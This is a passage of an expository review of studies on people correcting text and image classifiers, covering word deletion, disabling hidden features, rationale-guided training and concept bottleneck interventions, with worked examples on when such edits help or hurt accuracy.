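The average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test reviews. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). This is not quite consistent with the standard deviation they give, 0.019, which with 25 people would normally make an average drop of 0.011 significant. Either way, the edits didn't improve the classifiers on average. Some participants ended up with a better one, but the researchers couldn't find anything those people had done differently, and even their scores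 went up and down along the way.

The gap between the two sets of reviews is a sign of overfitting. Removing a single word changed the development score by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, yet removing 28 words changed the average test score by only 0.011. One feature in more than six thousand is unlikely to matter that much, so most of what participants saw was probably chance. A random forest varies slightly each time it is trained, and a few reviews can swing a score based on only 100. Someone who picks the better of two scores 56 times, always on the same 100 reviews, accumulates many lucky results, so the score on those reviews rises even if the classifier gets no better.

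Participants who ignored the scores avoided that problem, but they had to rely on their own sense of the word and ten fragments. Neither shows what else the classifier will lose when the word is removed.

### How one good fix can break other reviews

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word in its vocabulary and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The weights are +1.5 for "funny", +1.0 for "touching", −0.8 for "long", −1.0 for "slow" and −1.2 for "dull". A user sees that it has labeled "The trailer is funny, the film is slow" as positive, objects that a funny trailer doesn't make a good film, and deletes "funny" from the vocabulary. The first row of the table shows this review, and the other rows show reviews that the user never sees.

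| Review | True tone | Total with "funny" | Total without "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trailer is funny, the film is slow" | Negative | +0.5, wrong | −1.0, right |
| "Slow to start, then very funny" | Positive | +0.5, right | −1.0, wrong |
| "Too long, but funny throughout" | Positive | +0.7, right | −0.8, wrong |
| "The hero is dull but the villain is so funny" | Positive | +0.3, right | −1.2, wrong |
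| "Funny and touching" | Positive | +2.5, right | +1.0, right |
| "Long and not funny" | Negative | +0.7, wrong | −0.8, right |

The deletion corrects both errors but spoils three of the four correct predictions, so accuracy falls from four in six to three in six. The correction rate is 100% and the harm rate is 75%, a ratio of about 1.3. Under the break-even rule, with four right predictions and two wrong ones, the ratio needed to be above 2 for accuracy to improve. The user sees only the first row, where the edit worked.

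A smaller edit, adding the phrase "not funny" with a weight of −1.5, would have done better. It corrects the last review without changing the others, although it doesn't help with the review on the screen. Retraining can also reduce the damage from deleting a word, because other words, such as "laughed", partly make up for the deleted one. The movie-review classifier retrained after every removal and had thousands of other words and phrases to use, which is probably why 28 deletions changed its test score so little.

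### Simulated users with more data and less

Wu and colleagues then replaced the people with programs to see whether the result held in other conditions. Each simulated user kept editing until the program had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so fatigue didn't affect the outcome.

The simulated users edited in three ways. Some deleted words and phrases. Some replaced a word with longer phrases that contained it, such as "destroy the movie" in place of "destroy". The rest, like the user in the example above, took the most badly misclassified text and deleted or replaced words until its label was right. The simulated users also had three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, based on the emotional strength of the words, the development score, or a mixture that copied the 25 practitioners. The researchers ran every combination on movie reviews, tweets and emails (where the task was to detect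 spam), with three dataset sizes, three learning algorithms and four settings for how strongly training discouraged complex models. With 100 repeats of each, this came to 97,200 runs.

None of the ways of editing or deciding had a significant average effect on the test score. The researchers had expected repairing single texts to do worst, but it didn't. The program checked each set of the simulated users' repairs against the development set and could discard it, a safeguard that a person might not have. Such a check would catch the deletion of "funny" if the development set held enough reviews like the ones the deletion made the classifier get wrong.

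With 500 examples, a fifth of them used as the development set, the edits improved the classifiers slightly on average. With 1,000 they had no clear effect, and with 5,000 they made the classifiers slightly worse. The researchers plotted these averages without stating them, but they did report variances. The standard deviation of the change in F1 was about 0.02 with 500 examples and 0.01 with 5,000, so few simulated users moved the score by more than a few points in either direction. Adding more data improved the classifiers more than the edits did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that labeling more examples may be a better use of people's time.

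Edits also helped when the settings discouraged complexity very strongly, but those classifiers performed poorly both before and after the edits. On average, edits slightly improved classifiers for movie reviews and worsened those for tweets and spam.

### Switching off whole hidden features

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) cite these results as a reason to have people judge parts of the model instead of single words or predictions. Their classifiers were small neural networks that turned each text into 30 numbers, called hidden features. Each feature responded to certain phrases of two to four words, and a final layer weighed all 30 to choose a label.

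For each hidden feature, the researchers gathered the phrases in the training data that activated it and drew them as a word cloud, with the strongest ones largest. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and chose the label it suggested, if any. In the two main experiments, if the majority disagreed with how the final layer used the feature, the researchers switched it off by setting its weights to zero. They then retrained the final layer on the original data. A cloud shows much more of what activates a feature than one review does, so someone who saw "very funny", "so funny" and "funny throughout" side by side would be less likely to switch the feature off because of one misleading trailer.

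A preliminary experiment tested whether people could judge the word clouds. The researchers ranked the hidden features of a restaurant-review classifier by crowdworkers' ratings, then switched off ten at a time. F1 fell most without the ten best-rated features, fell less without the middle ten, and rose slightly without the ten worst. Each version lost ten features, so the differences must come from which ten it lost. The Boston hospital study had no such comparison. On a second classifier, which sorted product reviews into four categories, switching off even the ten worst-rated features slightly hurt performance.

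The next experiment concerned gender bias, and its results were mixed. One classifier predicted from short biographies whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After about 11 of its 30 features were switched off based on the crowdworkers' judgments, a measure of how unevenly its false positives fell on men and women dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives dropped from 0.338 to 0.149.

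On a classifier for abusive language, however, the same procedure increased gender bias. Many of the classifier's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the crowdworkers had left these on because the phrases were abusive. That explains why some bias remained, but not why it grew. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. This lowered most measures of bias, but it also lowered F1 by four points on texts from the same dataset and by one point on texts from another. A hidden feature can combine a good pattern with a bad one, and a person who can only switch the feature on or off can't remove the bad pattern without losing the good one.

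The last experiment tested classifiers on texts from a different source than their training data. One had learned to tell messages in a Christian newsgroup from messages in an atheist one, and about 14 of its features were switched off based on the crowdworkers' judgments. Its F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on messages from the same newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. The original classifier had used names such as Keith and Gregg as signs of atheism, which worked in the newsgroups but not on the web pages.

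The same approach gave a smaller gain for a classifier trained on clothing reviews, most of whose features were already sound. It lost six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews of children's clothes. Its average F1 rose on reviews of music, restaurants and various other products.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose a remedy in which people still judge single words. They were concerned that someone might agree with a model because they had just seen its estimate. If the system then treats that agreement as new evidence, it counts its training data twice.

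The study analyzed answers from 45 of the 48 students and researchers it recruited. The model, trained on 500 reviews, predicted star ratings for kitchen products from 824 words and phrases. Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words was relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

To correct for double counting, Daee and colleagues assumed that people combine what they see with what they already know according to Bayes' theorem, and then worked backward to find what they already knew. If the model shows a probability *m* and the person answers *u*, the person's own knowledge multiplies the odds that the word is relevant by

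[*u* / (1 − *u*)] ÷ [*m* / (1 − *m*)]

The model gave "best" a probability of 0.89. If a user also answers 0.89, the formula gives 1, meaning the user has added no information and the estimate should not change. A system that treated the answer as independent evidence would raise the estimate to about 0.98.

The error can also go the other way. The model gave "heavy" a probability of 0.20, and the participants who saw that figure answered 0.36 on average. They evidently thought the word was more relevant than the model had estimated. By the formula, their own knowledge multiplies the odds by 2.25, which raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.36, as they intended. But a system that treats 0.36 as independent evidence lowers the estimate to about 0.12, because 0.36 is below one half.

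The participants' answers helped even without the correction. On 4,649 test reviews, the mean squared error fell from 1.835 to 1.744 for people who had seen the model's estimates and to 1.749 for those who hadn't. The correction lowered the error further, to 1.705, and helped all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Ten of the 22 said they hadn't paid much attention to the estimates, and the correction helped those ten less on average. The slider's starting position may have influenced them more than they realized, or the correction may help for some reason besides double counting.

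### Why some edits helped and others didn't

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison settles the matter.

| Study | Labeled examples for training | What people could do | Result on texts from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 10 at the start | Add, remove and reweight words, and file messages | F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 from filing alone |
| Das and colleagues | 24 | Highlight words for each topic | Better with some methods, worse with others |
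| Daee and colleagues | 500 | Rate the relevance of words | Error down 5%, or 7% after correction |
| Wu and colleagues, practitioners | 400 | Delete words | F1 from 0.774 to 0.763 |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, religion | 863 | Switch off hidden features | F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 |

The amount of training data clearly matters. By the break-even rule, even clumsy edits should help a classifier trained on only ten messages, and Wu and colleagues' simulations show the same trend. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because people's input helped the kitchen-product model, which had 500 training reviews, but not the movie-review classifiers, which had 400.

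That difference more likely arose from what people could tell the model. The practitioners could only delete words, whereas people with sliders could also point out useful words that the model had undervalued. The model gave "good" a probability of 0.26 and "recommend" 0.16, and the people who saw those estimates answered 0.71 and 0.74. It hadn't learned from five hundred reviews that "good" matters, which any English speaker knows. EluciDebug's users likewise added about four words for every one they removed. Deleting a word only removes information, and a classifier trained on a few hundred examples has often already learned which words to ignore.

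Wu and colleagues also tested their classifiers only on texts from the same source as the training data. Removing a spurious feature looks harmful on such a test, as with the green stars in the photographs. The edits to the religion classifier would also have looked like a mistake if it had been tested only on newsgroup messages.

The evidence that a narrow view causes the harm is weaker than the phrase "local decision pitfalls" suggests. Simulated users who repaired one text at a time did no worse than the others. The classifiers in *FIND* differed from the movie-review ones in how much people could see, but also in their design, in what people edited and in the texts used for testing. None of these experiments changed only the view. Wu and colleagues' results do point to a different kind of narrowness, the use of the same 100 reviews to judge every edit.

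Expertise in machine learning made little difference to how people judged words, and the novices in the EluciDebug study did well without it. How firmly the system applies an edit may matter more. When users adjust a word's weight with a slider or bar, the training data can still outweigh a mistaken opinion, but when they delete a word, the classifier can no longer use it. In Das and colleagues' study, the methods that failed with real users' words were ones that relied heavily on those words.

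Das and colleagues cite a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that people can judge a word in about a fifth of the time it takes to label a document. EluciDebug's users didn't work that fast, making about 108 edits and filings in half an hour, while the people who only filed messages got through 182. When there are plenty of examples to label, labeling them may well be the better use of time. Word edits are easier to justify when examples are scarce, or when the classifier has to work on texts unlike any that users could label.

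## People who marked evidence a model should not have used

In the experiments above, some users deleted words from a classifier's vocabulary. Deleting a pixel from an image classifier makes little sense, because a corner that is background in one photo may contain the main object in the next. A person can instead mark the part of a particular image that the model should have ignored, and training on many such marks can change how the model treats other images. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call this explanatory interactive learning. The model shows a prediction and highlights its evidence, the person corrects whichever is wrong, and the model learns from the correction.

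Their program, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses examples for a person to label, often the ones on which the model is least certain. CAIPI also shows the person the model's predicted label and an explanation from LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an example mattered by altering them and recording how the prediction changes. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it without marking the explanation. If the label is right but LIME has highlighted something irrelevant, which Sun and colleagues call a lucky guess, the person marks the irrelevant part.

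### Two ways to train on a mark

Suppose a classifier tells boots from shirts. In the training photos, every boot has a bright patch in one corner and every shirt has a dark one, but the patches will be random in the photos people use the model on. The model correctly labels a photo of a boot, its explanation highlights the patch, and a person marks the patch as irrelevant.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced one way to use this mark in 2017, under the name "right for the right reasons". Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and their method adds a penalty to the loss. For one image, the loss is

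−∑ₖ *y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + *λ*₁ ∑ⱼ (*A*ⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ⱼ ∑ₖ log *p*ₖ)² + *λ*₂ ∑ᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

The part before *λ*₁ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y*ₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*. In the middle part, *x*ⱼ is the brightness of pixel *j*, and *A*ⱼ is 1 if the person marked that pixel and 0 if not. The symbol ∂/∂*x*ⱼ stands for the input gradient, which is how fast the quantity after it changes as the pixel gets brighter. The middle part therefore penalizes the model whenever a small change to a marked pixel would alter its probabilities. The last part discourages large parameters, written *θ*ᵢ. The values *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the strength of the middle and last parts.

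We can illustrate the effect by reducing each photo to two numbers. Shape is 1 for a boot and 0 for a shirt, and patch ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). One possible model scores a photo as shape + 3 × patch − 2, and another scores it as 4 × shape − 2. The logistic function turns each score into a probability that the photo shows a boot.

| Photo | Probability of "boot", model using mostly the patch | Probability of "boot", model using only shape |
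|---|---|---|
| Training shirt, patch 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Training boot, patch 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Copy of the boot, patch 0.1 | 33% | 88% |
| Copy of the boot, patch 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| Copy of the boot, patch 0.9 | 85% | 88% |

The models agree on both training photos, so the labels don't favor either, but the gradient penalty favors the shape-based model. For the patch-based model, the gradient on the marked patch is 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.88), or about −2.3, and its square is 5.2. With *λ*₁ at 0.1, this adds 0.52 to the loss, about four times the loss from giving the right answer a probability of only 88%. The shape-based model has no penalty, because changing the patch doesn't affect its output.

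CAIPI adds data instead of changing the loss. For each marked part, it makes copies of the image, changes that part at random in each copy and keeps the label. It could add the three copies in the table, all labeled "boot". The patch-based model gets one of them wrong and is unsure about another, so ordinary training now favors the shape-based model. Teso and Kersting also explain this geometrically, showing that a linear model must put zero weight on the patch if it has to give the same score to two copies that differ only in their patches.

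The gradient penalty needs a model whose gradients can be calculated, such as a neural network. The copies work with any classifier but make the training set larger. Both methods need people to mark more than one photo. If people mark only boots, CAIPI will never add a shirt with a bright patch to the training set, and the model can keep using brightness to predict that a photo shows a boot.

### Results with ideal marks

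Teso and Kersting tested their copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes in ten categories. They added a 4 × 4 pixel patch to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the patch's shade depended on the category of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A simple neural network trained on these pictures scored 48% on the test.

A simulated user, rather than a person, marked the patches using their known locations. The researchers added copies of each training picture with randomized patches. Adding one copy per picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty.

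In a smaller experiment, the labels fitted two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels of a colored grid and the other about three pixels at the top. Simulated marks steered one type of linear classifier toward whichever rule the researchers had chosen. They had little effect on another type, which wasn't suited to rules based on only a few features. Even a perfect mark may do little if the model can't easily represent what the person means.

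*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) used similar pictures to test whether it is better to mark what the model should ignore or what it should use. In one dataset, the patches were in random corners. In the other, they were in the same region for every picture of a category. Simulated users exactly outlined either the patch or the garment. The model was trained with a variant of the gradient penalty that works on a heatmap of important regions. For a marked patch, this penalty adds the squared heat inside the mark to the loss.

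| Patches | Measure | No feedback | Garment marked | Patch marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corners | Accuracy | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| Random corners | Overlap of heatmap and garment (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Fixed by category | Accuracy | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |
| Fixed by category | Overlap of heatmap and garment (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Marking the patch worked better than marking the garment, even for getting the heatmap onto the garment, but both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy. Hagos and colleagues think the better explanations outweigh this loss, which may be reasonable for someone who mainly wants to inspect the model.

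The likely reason is that there was little to correct. Without any feedback, this network was right about 88% of the time, compared with 48% for Teso and Kersting's, and its heatmaps hardly overlapped the patches. Hagos and colleagues also don't say whether the shades in their test pictures were random. If the shades still matched the categories, they were a useful clue, and accuracy would have fallen partly because the feedback had succeeded in teaching the network to ignore them.

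How the system applies a mark also affects accuracy. Hagos and colleagues list four other methods whose accuracy on these pictures ranges from 58.2%, for one that trains a model to focus on the right object, to 89.4%, for the input-gradient penalty.

### Why simulated marks overstate what people achieve

Teso and Kersting assumed that marks were "correct and complete", but acknowledged that people's marks may be neither. An incomplete mark could undo most of the benefit. Each patch in their pictures had a single shade, so if someone marks only three of a patch's four columns, the model can learn to use the remaining four pixels, which still reveal the category as well as all sixteen did.

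Wrong marks can make a model worse. If someone marks a boot's heel as irrelevant, CAIPI makes copies of the image with random pixels where the heel was and labels them all "boot". The model then learns to ignore a good clue, much as the movie-review classifiers could lose useful words.

The simulated user also marked all 60,000 training pictures in Fashion-MNIST, which would take a person 100 hours at six seconds each. The researchers had planted the spurious feature themselves, so they already knew that it occupied its own corner and that a model that used it would score worse on the test. In experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, real people marked the photos, and the gains were smaller.

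*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately people correct an explanation. Its 713 online participants saw heavily blurred photos that each contained a face, with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier didn't exist, and the researchers placed the boxes themselves to control which ones were wrong.

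In the first of two experiments, 359 people each judged 40 boxes. Of these, 24 were exactly right, eight covered a quarter of the correct area and eight missed it altogether. On average, the boxes covered 65% of the correct area before participants moved them and about 76% afterward. Participants reached 88% coverage on clearer images but only 62% on difficult ones.

The average combines a large improvement with a substantial loss. Participants raised the coverage of the wrong boxes from 12.5% to 69%, but lowered that of the right boxes from 100% to 80%. If people corrected each kind of box as they did here, but 90% of the boxes were right, they would reduce the average coverage from 91% to 79%. By the same reasoning as the break-even rule, their corrections would stop helping once about 74% of the boxes were right. The true threshold could be higher, because people might leave more boxes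 alone if they knew the model was good. Even so, a model that needs only a few corrections may well end up with worse boxes than it started with.

### Whether the order of a model's mistakes affects feedback

Pesenti and colleagues were mainly interested in order effects, which are changes in judgment caused by the order in which people see things. In an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system perform well relied on it too much and made more mistakes. If the same happened here, the quality of people's marks would depend on which images an active-learning algorithm showed them first.

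In Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment, one group saw most of the model's wrong boxes early, another saw most of them late and a third saw them spread evenly. The groups' final boxes were almost equally accurate, covering 75% or 76% of the correct area. Order had a clear effect only on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On those images, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they were slightly less inclined to follow the model.

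The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions, with a fake model update between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. In that session, each group's boxes covered 78% of the correct area, with only small differences between groups on right and wrong boxes. The groups also trusted the model about equally.

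Order therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least when the task is finding a face, which anyone can do. The experiments had no classifier to retrain, so they don't show how much the participants' errors would have affected predictions.

### When people's feedback starts to resemble the explanation

The explanation itself may influence people more than the order does. In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized online experiment on rationale feedback, which is feedback about a model's reasons as well as its answers. One group saw only an image classifier's predictions, and the other also saw explanations. People who saw explanations engaged more with the task, and their feedback more closely resembled the model's reasoning. The resemblance also varied with confidence.

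Greater resemblance could help or harm the model. The explanation may have drawn people's attention to details they would otherwise have overlooked, including some worth confirming or correcting. But it may also have persuaded them, in which case training on their feedback would involve the double counting that Daee and colleagues tried to correct. Retraining one model on each group's feedback and comparing the two on new images would show which effect was stronger. The results that Buck and colleagues summarize are about the feedback and don't show whether training on it made a model more accurate.

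Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, retrained a model as people worked with it, but only on the labels those people gave. They asked 36 crowdworkers to judge from short profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the profile, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw both along with a bar chart of the five features that had affected the prediction most.

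The model began with two labeled examples and an accuracy of 50% to 55%. Twenty answers raised its accuracy by 13.7 points when participants saw only profiles, by 11.7 when they also saw predictions, and by 11.8 when they saw explanations too. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Participants also worked with a model that had already learned from 200 correct labels, and its accuracy barely changed in any group.

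Participants who had done well in practice trials labeled more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. Those who had done badly labeled less accurately with explanations, because the explanations made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. With twelve people in each group, this result is tentative, but it suggests that explanations can make the least knowledgeable people's feedback worse.

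Participants who saw explanations also rated them and could add comments. They gave higher ratings when the model's prediction was correct. There was weaker evidence (*p* = 0.10) that they did so even when they had rejected the prediction. A system might use these ratings to spot corrections that are probably mistaken.

The comments were less useful than the ratings. Participants left 258 comments on explanations, and the researchers judged about 45% of them unusable because they contained too little information. Some, for example, only expressed agreement. In another 81 comments, participants wanted a feature to have more or less weight. One person wrote that "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Participants asked for a feature to be removed, added or reversed in its effect in only 28 comments. CAIPI can act on a request to remove a feature but not on one to reduce its weight,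 so it could have used at most 28 of the 258 comments, or 11%. The simulated users were unrealistic in this respect too, because they raised only the kind of objection the system could accept.

The comments were also far from complete. Participants who objected to weights usually mentioned only one of the features on the chart. Some participants made points that neither a mark nor a weight can express, for example that working hours matter less in farming and fishing than in other jobs.

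### The accuracy cost of matching human reasons

Some researchers collect rationales from people in advance, without showing them a model's explanations. A rationale here is the set of words that an annotator highlights to justify a label, so it explains the annotator's own judgment. Researchers can still use these highlights to test an assumption behind explanatory interactive learning, that a model given more human reasons will make better predictions.

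*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) added a second loss to the usual one. The second loss rewards a classifier for recognizing a text's category from the highlighted words alone, and penalizes it for recognizing the category from random words in the same text. For two small language models and a simpler classifier based on word counts, the researchers trained versions with different balances between the two losses, then chose one that seemed to offer a good compromise. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same classifier trained only on labels.

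| Task | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | −0.80 | −0.84 | −9.35 |
| Movie reviews | −0.28 | +0.28 | +0.56 |
| Tone of tweets | +0.09 | +0.37 | +0.24 |

Agreement with the human rationales rose in all nine cases. It rose most, by seven points, for the classifier that lost more than nine points of accuracy. Accuracy rose in five cases, by less than a point each. The researchers picked the versions by looking at test results, which tends to favor versions that did well by luck, so the true losses in accuracy may be somewhat larger.

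Resck and colleagues argue that the method has a built-in trade-off. Training on labels alone finds the parameters that best fit those labels, so adding another objective cannot improve the fit on the training texts and may worsen it. On new texts, a looser fit can help if it reduces overfitting. Experiments are needed to show whether human rationales help on new texts.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether a measure called sufficiency could predict when training a model on rationales, the words people highlight as evidence for a label, would improve its predictions. Sufficiency is the probability the model gives the label from the full text minus the probability it gives from the highlighted words alone. A result near zero means that the highlighted words are enough by themselves, which might suggest that a model would learn best from them.

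The researchers trained four small language models on 14 versions of tasks such as judging movie reviews and detecting hate speech. They added a loss that pushed each model's attention, the weights that control how much it draws on each word, toward the highlighted words. This improved the F1 score, averaged over three runs, on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. Of the 56 pairings of model and task, 27 improved, but only about ten improved consistently across the runs.

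Sufficiency didn't predict which ones would improve. Models were often more accurate on texts where the highlighted words were not enough on their own. This may be partly because of how sufficiency is calculated, since the difference between a model's confidence in the right label on the full text and on the highlighted words alone can be large only when its confidence on the full text is high.

In the hate-speech data, several annotators highlighted words in each text. Models mostly gained more from all the words that any annotator had highlighted than from only the words that every annotator had. On this data, leaving out words that some annotators considered relevant did more harm than including words that others disputed.

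### Whether accuracy rises on other data

As with the green stars in the photographs, a loss of accuracy on familiar data can come with a gain on other data. Resck and colleagues tested this on one of their hate-speech classifiers, using tweets from a separate collection focused on hatred of particular groups. The version that had lost 0.8 points on the original data gained 0.47 on the new tweets. A version trained to follow the rationales more closely gained 1.32 points on the new tweets but lost 3.64 on the original data. If both kinds of text matter equally, the first version is worthwhile only when at least 63% of the texts to be classified resemble the new collection, and the second only when at least 73% do.

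Kamp and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they tested a model on new topics. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a given topic, such as the minimum wage. Training with rationales raised its F1 score by about 1% on the topics it had trained on and by 14% on new ones. Models for this task tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of the general features of an argument, and human highlights can help them avoid relying on this spurious feature.

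But the same highlights did not improve the other three models' predictions on new topics. Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ferreira and colleagues in which guiding a model with rationales did not reliably improve its predictions on data from elsewhere. Human reasons can make a model more accurate on unfamiliar data, but so far this has depended heavily on the task and the model. Developers need labeled examples from the new setting to check whether accuracy has improved there.

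## People who corrected an image classifier's intermediate concepts

Correcting an intermediate concept, such as the color of a bird's wing, can change a single prediction immediately, whereas a mark on a photo changes a model's predictions only after retraining.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a type of classifier that lets people correct its intermediate concepts. The first part of the model turns an image into values for a list of named concepts, and the second part predicts the label from those values alone. When a person replaces a value, only the second part has to run again.

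### Corrections from an answer key

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on two tasks. In the first, a model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In the second, a model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had the right values.

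A program, not a person, made these corrections by looking up the recorded value of each concept and inserting it. Most of the x-ray values were one radiologist's judgments, but the radiologist wasn't responding to the model. For the birds, the researchers had used a majority vote to give every member of a species the same attributes. To look up the "true" wing color in a test photo, the program therefore needed the species, which was what the model was supposed to predict. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. They also say that studies with people are needed to show that a radiologist and a model do better together.

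Even correcting concepts to their true values didn't always help. Researchers trained one x-ray model with much more weight on predicting the grade than the concepts, so its concept values didn't match their names very well. Replacing these values with the true ones slightly increased the model's error.

Researchers still often take corrections from an answer key instead of from people. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that "human intervention" raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong, but this intervention automatically added a concept from the correct class. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated corrections only on images that the model had misclassified, so it couldn't measure how often corrections make a right prediction wrong.

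*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports both rates for bird photos. Increasing the values of concepts that the answer key listed as present fixed 60.67% of the model's errors, but even these answer-key corrections spoiled 9.92% of its right answers. The model started at 76.46% accuracy, so by the break-even rule, the first rate had to be more than 3.2 times the second to improve accuracy. It was 6.1 times the second, and accuracy rose to 83.16%.

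### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had real people change the concepts.

In their expert study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, some of them trainees, each diagnosed ten photos as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", to predict whether the growth was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of its test images but only 70% of the images in the study. The doctors saw the model's label and concepts, and could update the label by moving a slider for each concept between absent and present. One of the two groups of doctors also saw heatmaps of the parts of the photo the model used to predict each concept.

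In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. A model suggested moves in every game but the first. The concepts described the cards, including the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as right if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

Half of the players had an accurate model, which got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves right. The other half had a model that the researchers had trained partly on aces and sevens in a different style, so it misread some ordinary cards. It got 96.4% of concepts right but only 81.3% of moves. Within each half, one group saw only the suggested move, a second group also saw the concepts, a third group could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth group had sliders and heatmaps.

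Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them, making 243 changes. Furby and colleagues compared the model's concepts and labels before and after these changes. The concepts mostly became more accurate or stayed about the same for the doctors and for players with the inaccurate model. The accurate model had almost nothing to correct, and changes to its concepts tended to make them worse at first.

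The labels improved less than the concepts. In the expert study, label accuracy stayed about the same after one to three changes, apart from a small gain after a single change in the group with heatmaps. With the accurate blackjack model, accuracy fell slightly after the first changes and sharply after more. The notable gain was with the inaccurate model, where accuracy rose or stayed level. The researchers plotted these results without stating the figures, and the error bars are wide where people made many changes.

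We would expect this pattern from the break-even rule. For a model that is right 98.9% of the time, the correction rate must be about 88 times the harm rate, compared with 4.3 times for one that is right 81.3% of the time. The exact thresholds would differ if people mostly changed concepts in hard cases.

The researchers also scored the decisions people made after seeing the model's output. Doctors who had used the sliders averaged 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for those who hadn't. The table gives the players' averages.

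| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, but didn't use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, but didn't use the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, and used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts improved players' moves (*p* = 0.042). Players who used the sliders did not do significantly better than players who had sliders but didn't use them (*p* = 0.195). That difference was largest with the inaccurate model, but players chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have been paying more attention anyway. With the accurate model, the best-scoring group could see the concepts but not change them, and even that group would probably have scored higher by following every suggestion.

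### Errors that cancel

A correction can spoil a label even when the person is right about the concept. Suppose a model decides between two species of bird by calculating

3*A* + 2*B* − 2.5

and predicts the first species if the result is above zero. *A* is its value for "striped chest" and *B* its value for "white throat". A bird of the first species has a striped chest but no white throat, so the true values are *A* = 1 and *B* = 0. The model estimates 0.6 and 0.5.

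| Values used | *A* | *B* | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimates | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Right |
| Only *B* corrected | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 | Wrong |
| Only *A* corrected | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Right |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |

The chest estimate is too low, which takes 1.2 off the score, and the throat estimate is too high, which adds 1.0. The two errors nearly cancel. Correcting only the throat estimate leaves the score 1.2 too low, which flips the label.

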